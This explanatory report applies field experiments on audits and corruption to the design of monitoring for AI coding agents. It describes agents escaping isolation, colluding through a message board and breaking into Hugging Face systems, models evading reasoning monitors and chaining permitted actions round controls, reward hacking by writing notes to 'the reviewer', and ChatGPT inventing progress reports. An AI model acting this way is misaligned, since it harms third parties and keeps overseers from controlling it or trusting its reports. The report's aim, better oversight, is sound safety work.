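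Later studies suggest that 0.6 is high but possible. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, with a range from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent models would have been expected to share less than one such error. Kohli estimated how many independent votes n models are worth:

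effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine models, this gives about 2.2. With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of models would give only about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the majority. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so models might share fewer errors on code with a clear fault.

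*SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online products, had a similar result. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was worth about 2.6 independent votes, although it beat every individual judge. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 20% of the software company's 20 daily failures.

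| Relationship between the two checkers | Correlation | Share both miss | Failures missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4.0% | 0.8 |
| Different families, product labels | 0.34 | 9.4% | 1.9 |
| Average pair, sentence judgements | 0.39 | 10.2% | 2.0 |
| Same family, product labels | 0.53 | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Most alike pair, sentence judgements | 0.60 | 13.6% | 2.7 |
| Identical misses | 1 | 20.0% | 4.0 |

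A second checker from another model family would therefore help, but it would still miss more than twice as many failures as an independent one. *SynthAVE* also found that changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family. This casts some doubt on Clinton's view that reviewing agents with separate, narrow tasks don't share blind spots, though the judges in *SynthAVE* all had the same task. Planting faults would show how strongly the misses of the company's own reviewing agents are correlated.

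### How much weight to give peer reports

Reports from peer agents can be useful even when the peers are unreliable. Suppose some other agent sees each of the software company's 20 daily failures, and these agents report 10% of them. Reviewers would get two real reports a day, while 300 random reviews would find 0.6 failures. If the agents also wrongly report 1% of harmless work, reviewers would have about 100 false reports to check. About one report in 50 would be real, ten times the rate among randomly chosen transcripts, and checking them all would take a third of the reviewing budget.

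However, a lack of reports would be only weak evidence that a transcript was free of failures. Eighteen failures would remain among roughly 9,900 unreported transcripts, a rate of 0.18%, compared with 0.20% before anyone reported anything. If the agents reported 90% of failures instead, the rate would fall to about 0.02%. The company needs to know what share of failures its agents report before it reduces other checks, and random audits of unreported work can help it find out.

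Some of the weaknesses come from how the company uses its agents. It can choose reviewing agents that have reliably reported cheating in tests, preferably from a different model family than the coding agents. It can start each review in a fresh session, so that a cheat seen in one review doesn't affect the next. Fresh sessions lose some of the knowledge that makes peers useful, but the coding agents can still pass on what they notice. The company can also follow Vaid's advice and run tests hidden from the coding agents before accepting any work.

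A safety lead would need closer checking than the other agents because it can edit any file, and the others may stop looking for problems once it approves a release. The company could set aside a few of its 300 daily reviews for the lead's transcripts, to check whether it ran the merged product on realistic data and acted on what it found.

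## Trials and records of audits among people

The experiments on agent teams show little about how behaviour changes over months when a higher chance of audit puts people's money and jobs at risk. Researchers in Indonesia, Brazil and India have tested this by working with governments to increase audits for a group chosen by lottery. Later differences between this group and the others were therefore probably due to the extra audits.

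### Road builders who knew an audit was coming

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, and a local team bought the materials and hired the workers. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that the agency would definitely audit their project.

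Olken measured theft as the difference between what each village reported spending on its road and an estimate of the road's cost that didn't depend on the auditors. To make the estimate, engineers dug ten holes in each road to measure the layers of material, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to see how much material normally gets lost during construction.

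On average, 27.7% of the money for roads was missing in villages with the usual audit rate, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The margin of error on this 8.5-point difference just included zero. With smaller works such as culverts included, the difference was 9.1 points and the margin excluded zero. With another method of comparing the villages, the difference for roads alone was 4.8 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

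The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than villages audited only afterwards.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as an incomplete ledger or a missing receipt, and would rarely have supported a prosecution. Officials were therefore much less likely to be punished than to be audited. However, the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which could lose a village head votes. In villages where the head was due for re-election within two years, audits reduced the missing share to about 6%.

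In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it. Olken suspects that the jobs for relatives replaced some of the theft, although officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

The audits appear to have been worth their cost. Each cost about $335 and reduced the money going to corrupt officials by about $468. But the experiment compared only a 4% chance of audit with a 100% chance. Olken thinks a 50% or even 25% chance might have achieved most of the benefit at a much lower cost.

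### Villagers as monitors

In the same villages, Olken tested whether residents could do the monitoring. Officials had to account for their spending at three public meetings. Few ordinary villagers attended these because custom required an invitation. In about a third of the villages, the researchers distributed 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting. In another third, they also attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and had someone read out a summary of the replies.

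The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. But each approach reduced the share of money missing by only an estimated 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

One reason seems to be that people monitored what affected them personally. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up about two-thirds of the spending on roads. Workers had good reason to complain about unpaid wages, while the whole village shared the loss from missing gravel. In a pipeline, coding agents might report a broken function that blocks their own task but ignore a security hole that doesn't.

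The missing money fell by about 5 to 9 points when schools handed out the forms, but did not fall when neighbourhood heads did. The comments on the forms from the heads were also more favourable. The heads had apparently given them to people who supported the project. A company that lets a planner or manager agent decide which reports reach a human reviewer could have the same problem.

Monitoring by villagers may have worked better where nobody expected an audit. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages without a planned audit and none in villages with one. They argue that effective monitoring from above can discourage people from monitoring for themselves. If so, a company that adds random audits to peer monitoring may gain less than the sum of what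 each achieves alone.

### The same rise in audit risk, with different results

In Brazil, a much smaller rise in audit risk reduced one kind of misconduct and had no clear effect on two others (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018, *Audit risk and rent extraction*). The federal audit agency already chose municipalities by public lottery, which gave each one about a 5% chance of an audit per year. In May 2009, in an experiment designed with the researchers, the agency drew 120 municipalities and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised the chance for each of the 120 to 25%. The researchers then compared the findings from those 30 audits with those from 90 municipalities that had faced the usual risk.

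| Problem | Rate at about 5% audit risk | Estimated change at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | Down 15 points |
| Audited money involved in corrupt purchasing | 18% | Down 10 points |
| Households that health workers visited less than once a month | 50% | About zero |
| Households receiving the wrong welfare payment for their income | 14% | About zero |

Zamboni and Litschig attribute the pattern to differences in what auditors could prove and what happened to those caught. Purchasing officials have to document every step, so an audit produces evidence for a court, and they can go to prison. Health workers can dispute a complaint that they didn't visit, and the worst they face is losing their job. Welfare fraud was fairly rare even at the usual audit risk, probably because local administrators and neighbours can see how many children a family has and roughly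 how well off it is. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment can't confirm it because the penalties and the quality of the evidence weren't varied.

The null results are also less certain than the table suggests. The result for home visits is consistent with anything from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 21 points, so the effect could be substantial. The estimate for welfare payments is more precise, with a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points either way.

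Zamboni and Litschig, unlike Olken, had no independent measure of corruption, so officials who expected an audit may just have hidden it better. But corruption also fell when the researchers counted only violations that are hard to hide, such as using a purchasing method that illegally limits competition. Officials could also have moved corruption to money that the federal agency doesn't audit, or waited until the risk of an audit returned to normal. The researchers found no sign of this in spending patterns but couldn't rule it out.

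The higher audit risk required about 24 extra audits at $50,000 each, or $1.2 million. If only a tenth of the money involved in corrupt purchases was wasted or stolen, the reduction in corruption would have saved about $6 million. It is unknown whether a permanent increase would work as well, because officials might learn to get round it. Zamboni and Litschig mention an Indian programme to record nurses' attendance that reduced absences at first but was completely ineffective after 18 months, because its administrators undermined it.

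### Checking the auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the auditors were the main problem. Highly polluting factories there must have a private firm measure their pollution three times a year and send a report to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that reports a violation may lose a client. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently made up readings without taking samples.

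Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new audit system at about half of 473 factories for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned auditors to the factories at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

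Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring auditors who were more honest to begin with. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution levels. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

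Because the researchers introduced all these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeating some readings would do little good if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. The researchers also see the repeated readings as a substitute for the planted faults that Rahman proposed, since pollution varies enough on its own to reveal whether an auditor measured it.

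The software company might have a similar weakness without noticing. Suppose each of its four reviewing agents rejects a certain bad change 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A coding agent that can resubmit the change to each reviewer in turn has a 34% chance of getting it approved, compared with 10% for a single review. The company can prevent this by choosing the reviewing agent at random and sending any resubmission back to the same one.

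### Adding random inspections

The same researchers ran a separate trial, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the rate at which the regulator's own inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of factories, and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 factories, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such trials. Compliance with the pollution limits improved only slightly.

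In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that factories in the group with more visits were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the limits. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions five times the standard. A company that judged its monitoring by the number of problems flagged could likewise count many minor faults as a success, even if it missed the serious ones.

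The regulator had been fairly good at choosing which factories to inspect. It visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues built a model of these choices. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

This result is compatible with making some random audits. The trial added random visits to a system that already inspected the worst suspects often, so it shows only that the next visit should usually go to a suspect. If a chosen visit reduces pollution three times as much as a random one, making a tenth of all visits random would lose only about 7% of the reduction.

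In return, the regulator would learn about factories it had wrongly assumed to be clean. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was skilled at targeting but had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. They relied on the random visits to work out how valuable the regulator's choices were.

Small penalties may also explain part of the weak result. Most random visits reached ordinary violators, who had little to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme ones. In a 2014 working paper on the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a factory about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the other group. In audit games, raising the chance of detection does little when the penalty is small. In the trial with private auditors, by contrast, random checks of readings were part of a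 system that worked, and inaccurate auditors lost pay in the second year.

### When people can predict where auditors will look

Targeting is riskier when those being audited can move their misconduct to places the auditors neglect. A dishonest manager can choose which account to falsify, whereas a factory can't easily transfer its pollution to a cleaner factory. *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud* (Bowlin, 2011) tested this in a simplified laboratory game. Some participants played auditors who had to divide their resources between accounts, and others played managers who could misstate those accounts.

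Some accounts had a high risk of error for reasons unrelated to fraud, and others seemed safe. The auditors concentrated on the high-risk accounts, as standard risk-based auditing recommends. The managers took advantage by falsifying the low-risk accounts more often.

Bowlin then asked some of the auditors to predict what managers would expect them to do and how managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. A dissertation version of this research, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, found that they used more resources overall and put almost all of the increase into those accounts. Auditors given a larger budget also used more resources, but the prompt still helped.

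The prompt therefore showed only that auditors can notice the gap when asked to think about it, not that they can cover it without extra work. Experienced professional auditors might already notice it without being asked. The managers in the game also knew they were playing against an auditor, while a real manager may not know which accounts seem safe.

A company that uses a model to choose which transcripts to review could try a similar prompt, asking the model which kinds of work an agent would expect to escape review, and then shift some reviews to that work. Nobody has shown that a prompt designed for human auditors works on models, so the company should first test it by planting faults in work that looks safe.

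Auditors also respond to the chance that someone will check their own work. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned how many hours to spend on different accounts. They planned about seven more hours for unpaid customer bills when the risk of a regulator inspecting that part of the audit was high rather than low, although the risk of an error in the account was the same. They took hours away from accounts that were more likely to contain errors but less likely to be inspected. If the software company always rechecks its human reviewers' work on payment code, they may neglect everything else, so it should also recheck a random sample of their other work.

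### Records that come from someone else

Audits matter less when a third party has already reported the facts. In Denmark, employers report wages and banks report interest directly to the tax authority, while self-employed people report much of their own income. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) examined how third-party reporting affects tax evasion among more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

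The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Third parties report most income in Denmark, so the overall rate of evasion was modest. Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to report more of their own income the next year. Neither changed the income that third parties reported, where there was almost no evasion to correct.

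The lottery determined who got an audit or a letter, but people's type of income was not random. People who choose self-employment may differ from employees in other ways, so part of the gap in evasion could reflect those differences. Auditors can also miss cash income that leaves no record, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one.

For the software company, an agent's statement that all its tests passed is like self-reported income. The test server's record is closer to an employer's report, provided the agent can't edit it. A simple program can compare the two for all 10,000 transcripts a day without any reviewer time. The company can then use its 300 careful reviews for matters that have no independent record, such as whether an agent was right to judge a change safe.

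### Tips and the frauds nobody finds

Many frauds are discovered because someone reports them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips first exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audits 14%, reviews by managers 13% and external audits 3%. About half of the tips came from employees, and many of the others came from customers and suppliers.

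These figures are a good reason to give people an easy way to report what they see. They don't show that tips catch 43% of all frauds, because the survey includes only frauds that somebody detected and a fraud examiner then investigated.

Suppose a group of companies has 200 frauds, of which 100 are noticeable to colleagues and 100 are hidden from them. Tips expose 43 of the noticeable frauds and none of the hidden ones. Audits expose seven of each kind, none of which were also exposed by tips. A survey of detected frauds would show that tips exposed about three times as many as audits, 43 compared with 14. Yet tips would have exposed only about 22% of all the frauds, and only audits would have exposed any of the hidden ones. The survey results would be the same if there were another 1,000 hidden frauds that nobody ever found.

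The survey also can't show which method is the best use of a budget. A company may have thousands of employees who could give a tip and only a few auditors, so audits could find fewer frauds in total but more per hour of work. The figures also leave out frauds that people never attempt because they fear an audit.

A thorough examination of randomly chosen accounts could show the share of frauds that tips expose, just as the software company's random audits can show the share of failures that its agents report.

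### What carries over to agents

Automated pipelines need an independent measure just as much as human audits do. Olken could tell that audits reduced theft because engineers had measured the roads, and the Gujarat researchers could tell that auditors were lying because other people had repeated the auditors' readings. The company needs something similar, such as a strong reviewer who examines a few randomly chosen cases in depth without seeing the first verdict. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a fall in reported failures means that the agents have improved or that the monitors have got worse.

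The number of checks that was enough in these trials would be too few for the company's pipeline, because failures there are far rarer than misconduct was in the trials. In Gujarat, 29% of audits gave a false reading, so repeating ten at random would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one. Only 0.2% of the company's transcripts contain a failure, so even if its reviewing agents approved every bad change, repeating ten of their reviews would have only about a 2% chance of exposing a wrong approval. The company therefore needs to plant faults to test its reviewing agents, while the Gujarat researchers could rely on ordinary readings.

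Evidence is easier to collect from agents than from people. Brazil's auditors couldn't prove that a health worker had missed a visit, but a complete transcript can show whether an agent ran a test or opened a file. Findings about punishment apply less well to agents, which may have nothing like an official's fear of prison or of losing an election.

The effects of audits on people may still carry over to the suppliers and employees who run the agents. In Indonesia, audits worked best on village heads who would soon face an election. A supplier whose contract is soon up for renewal has a similar reason to care about audit results. The company could therefore schedule audits shortly before renewal and tell the supplier in advance that it will use the results.

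Choosing agents' instructions by audit results, like training on those results, can favour faults that the audits miss. If the audits cover the code but not the commands that agents run while writing it, a company may end up with instructions that lead agents to write clean code but run commands carelessly.

The company could test whether its own agents respond to audits by randomly assigning half of them to a higher review rate, telling those agents about it, and comparing how often the two groups fail. At a failure rate of 0.2%, it would need about 23,500 independent reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate. That would take its entire reviewing budget for more than five months.

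The company would get an answer much sooner by using tasks that tempt agents to cheat, like the problems with a faulty test in Vaid's experiments. If 40% of agents normally cheated on such a task and the notice halved that rate, about 80 agents in each group would be enough. The company would have to repeat the trial whenever it changed models, because some of the models Vaid tested cheated often and one never did.

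## How AI companies monitor their own agents

The software company in the running example can carefully review 3% of its transcripts, while OpenAI has a model read nearly everything its internal coding agents do. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system as of March 2026, when it had been running for five months and had reviewed tens of millions of transcripts.

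After an agent finished a session, GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. Within 30 minutes it gave the session a category and a severity rating, and sent suspicious cases to people. Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic was outside the system, mostly from custom or local set-ups.

About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, which is few enough for people to investigate them all. Many of these came from staff who were deliberately provoking the agents, and no real conversation received the highest rating. Even if OpenAI had reviewed only 20 million transcripts, one in 20,000 would have set off a moderate alert, while the hypothetical screen in the running example flagged one in 19. The low rate could mean that serious misconduct was very rare or that the monitor missed much of it.

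According to Tarre, OpenAI couldn't yet measure with confidence what share of failures the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees probably notice mainly the obvious failures. A monitor that caught 100 obvious failures and missed 100 subtle ones could flag every case employees reported and still have a recall of only 50%.

The monitor was still useful. In one case, an agent kept looking for ways around a restriction, and OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. After OpenAI rewrote them, such incidents became less common but didn't stop.

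### The evaluation outside the system

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, worked together through an improvised message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this.

OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents didn't help, because it didn't cover this evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated on internal use of its most capable models and on its largest training runs. It considered these the riskiest work because they combined capable models with access to tools and sensitive systems. The evaluation had the same combination, and its agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products because it was meant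 to test what the models could do.

A coverage figure therefore means little without a list of the work it leaves out. Suppose that each day the software company monitors 99.9% of its 10,000 ordinary transcripts, but also tests new models on 500 tasks with no monitor. It covers 95% of its agents' work. But if 4% of the test runs contain a failure, they produce 20 failures, as many as all the ordinary work. The company's overall recall then can't exceed 50%, even with a perfect monitor.

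The evaluation itself contained a strong signal that OpenAI could have used to target its audits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board. Nobody knew beforehand how useful these signals would be, but a company could reasonably direct some of its reviews to agents that have been stuck on the same task for a long time.

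### Warnings that people saw

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem several times before they understood it. The table follows OpenAI's account, except for the alert on 27 June, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board |
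| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed a shared software service | The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A security alert reported unusual use of login credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs and investigated |

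Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. They found the Hugging Face credentials two days later, nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs.

More coverage wouldn't have been enough without a better response to alerts. Staff had traced the activity in June to agents communicating with one another, but judged that it didn't justify stopping. Reviewers who see many false alarms come to expect them. In the running example, only 3.5% of the screen's flags are real, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right more than 96% of the time.

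Anthropic had a similar problem with the tasks it uses to train its models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged tasks that models could pass by cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss. It could also measure how often reviewers miss real faults by mixing tasks with known faults into their queue, as the software company can plant faults to test its reviewing agents.

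### Anthropic's wider monitoring

Anthropic's monitoring had the same gap as OpenAI's. The company already used *offline monitoring* for its internal coding agents, reviewing their work after they had acted. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. In July 2026, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. An outside organisation had run these evaluations and mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic now considers such third-party evaluations the most important work that its monitoring missed.

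By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. It had also built a classifier for evaluations. If an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before any damage is done, ends the task and alerts a person.

Extending a monitor to each new kind of work still leaves out any kind that nobody has listed. Anthropic is therefore also building controls into its internal *inference*, the service that runs its models, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Every agent has to call a model before it can act, so controls in this service can cover all agents that use it, including those in evaluations. The software company could send its agents' model calls through the same gateway as their other outside requests, but the gateway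 would not cover agents that employees run through private accounts.

Outside evaluators remain a problem because Anthropic doesn't control their systems. It has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyberattack safeguards to watch each agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run, and to stop the run if the agent exceeds what the exercise allows. To do this, the monitor needs a description of the exercise that lists the permitted targets. Attacking a server may be part of a hacking test, and only that list shows whether the attack is allowed.

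### Layers of review

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after the July incident. Its new system, which it described in full on 29 October, has four automated layers and then people:

1. *Activation probes*, small classifiers that look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity.
2. A reviewing model.
3. An agent that investigates suspicious cases.
4. A wider automated investigation.

OpenAI says its probes check every token the model produces, and later monitoring layers use more computing power on fewer cases. These later layers check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

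The full sequence of an agent's actions matters because the agent can break a rule through steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that could work alone for very long periods. Existing controls approved or blocked one action at a time, and the model sometimes got round them by combining permitted actions. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the task until the user has looked at what happened.

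Using several kinds of evidence also protects against missing problems if one kind fails. OpenAI found in adversarial tests that Astra, its next group of models, could evade monitors that read the models' reasoning. Probes and records of actions don't depend on what the model writes about itself, although they may have other weaknesses.

### A random 5% of what looks safe

Each flagged case goes to the next layer, along with a random 5% of the unflagged work to show what the earlier layer missed.

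In the running example, the software company's screen flags 517 of its 10,000 transcripts. Under such a rule, a random 5% of the other 9,483 would add about 474, which nearly doubles the number of transcripts in the next layer. The screen misses two failures on a normal day, and the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Over 20 working days, that chance rises to 87%. If the screen missed 182 failures a day instead, the first day's sample would contain about nine of them.

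A model reads this sample, so it can be much larger than the 50 unflagged transcripts that the company's reviewers could read. But if the next layer runs on the same model as the screen, it may miss the same failures, and the random 5% will then seem to confirm that the screen is working. Careful human review of a small part of the sample would guard against this.

In an estimate of how many failures the first layer misses, each one found in the sample would count as 20.

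### The cost of monitoring and the time to respond

OpenAI put the computing power used for its monitoring in August at roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. Monitoring in layers reduces the computing power needed. If the software company's second layer used as much computing power to read a transcript as the agent used to produce it, reading every transcript would double the company's computing bill. Reading only the 991 transcripts that the screen and the random sample pass on would add about 10%, plus the cost of running the screen.

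Even OpenAI approached full coverage in stages. In August it required the new monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, which it thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of first detecting something worrying. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This new rule requires evidence to justify continuing, whereas in June on-call staff let an evaluation continue because they didn't think the evidence justified stopping it.

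An hour is still too slow to stop a single destructive act, which may take seconds. But catching the agents within an hour would have made a large difference in July, when they spent more than a week in systems they weren't supposed to reach. A company that needs protection against both kinds of incident should block the few actions that could do irreversible damage until a person or an automated system has checked them, as Anthropic's classifier does, and use the slower, more thorough layers for everything else.

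### Tests on past incidents

OpenAI tests its monitors by running them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and trying to defeat the system. It found that the monitor flagged 79.6% of recorded incidents as urgent, and over 90% when lower severity ratings also counted. So the monitor flagged at least half of the incidents that it failed to mark as urgent, but rated their severity too low. If people respond quickly only to urgent alerts, they will be slow to respond to these incidents.

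The strongest reviewing model flagged 79.6% of the incidents as urgent, while two weaker models flagged 63.4% and 20.4%. At those rates, the software company would receive urgent alerts for about 16, 13 or 4 of its 20 daily failures. Running the weakest model four times wouldn't close the gap if it missed the same failures each time. False-alarm rates matter just as much when comparing the models, because a model can flag more incidents by flagging more of everything.

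Recorded incidents also include only the failures that somebody noticed, just as a survey of fraud examiners includes only the frauds they know about. A monitor could do well on them and still do badly on the kinds of failure that have always gone unnoticed. And a company can tune its monitor to past incidents. When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts after the July incident, it used what it had learned to make its monitors better at finding that kind of behaviour. This is sensible, but a monitor tuned this way will probably be better at catching similar incidents than new kinds of failure.

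OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer from its products on a set of transcripts from the July incident, and its technical report says the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a separate test, agents on the same evaluation were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI already had these safeguards but had not applied them to this work. The replay can't show how people would have responded to the flags, and in June they had an alert and let the evaluation continue.

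Replays that run the agent again, instead of having a monitor read old transcripts, have another weakness because an agent doesn't always do the same thing twice. OpenAI put its long-running model back into a few situations where it had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor. The monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything it missed to be minor, such as an agent looking through other computers for no good reason. But some of the original failures may never have come up in the second test.

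### Keeping monitors out of the training reward

OpenAI doesn't lower a model's score in training when a monitor flags misconduct, because that would also favour misconduct that the monitor misses.

Suppose a model can cheat openly, which the monitor detects 90% of the time, or quietly, which it detects 10% of the time. A successful cheat raises the score by 1, and a detected one lowers it by 1. On average, open cheating then lowers the score by 0.8, and quiet cheating raises it by 0.8. Training would push the model from open to quiet cheating. If it still cheated as often, flags would fall by almost 90%, and the company might conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

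Fixing the task so that cheating earns nothing is safer. The model then gains nothing by hiding, and the monitor can still be used to check independently whether the fix worked. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026. During training, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and continued from an earlier version of the model.

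Repairs take time, and new tasks can arrive faster than anyone can check them. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as cheating or broken set-ups. It also found that some training had accidentally scored the model's reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. It later built a classifier to block escape attempts during training, and modified it to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

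If the software company uses one monitor's flags to choose instructions or suppliers, it could reserve a second monitor, preferably from a different model family, for measuring the results.

### Clues from users

Most monitors look for failures that somebody has anticipated. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) tried to find failures without anticipating them, by looking for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Models searched past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it, then tried to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that could explain the change.

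OpenAI's models were roughly twice as likely to break the company's rules for their behavior in conversations where the mood worsened. In one, a user asked for a program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without first asking what the user meant. A reviewer could easily have approved the code. The mistake became clear only when the user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

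A signal that doubles the yield is useful but weak compared with the hypothetical screen in the running example, which raised the yield 17-fold. Suppose that 10% of conversations show a worsening mood and that these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a failure. A company that reviewed only those conversations would miss about 82% of all failures. Users can also be happy with something harmful. One flagged user wanted help with messages asking another person for money, a common pattern in romance scams. The model detected the case because the messages themselves expressed distress, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

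The quality of the reviewing model mattered here too. GPT-5 rated the severity of problems more accurately than o3, an older OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the still older o1. Better models also found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms.

Agents in the middle of a pipeline have no users whose mood could change, but the company can look for similar reactions. A customer might ask for the same feature twice, an employee might undo an agent's change, or a reviewing agent might send the same work back three times. Each may be a response to a failure that no rule describes. The company should check how much a signal raises the yield before moving many of its 300 reviews to cases flagged by that signal.

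### Failures that show only in averages

Some failures don't appear in any single transcript. In one conversation Sheahan describes, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same question about whether to continue, eight times in a row. Each question was harmless, and only the repetition annoyed the user.

Patterns across thousands of transcripts are even harder to see. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of old transcripts, including those from a training run that had helped to produce the model behind most of the attack. During that run, the model became more likely to probe the computer systems around it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A company that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this rise, so companies need to count failures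 by kind and severity and compare the counts over time.

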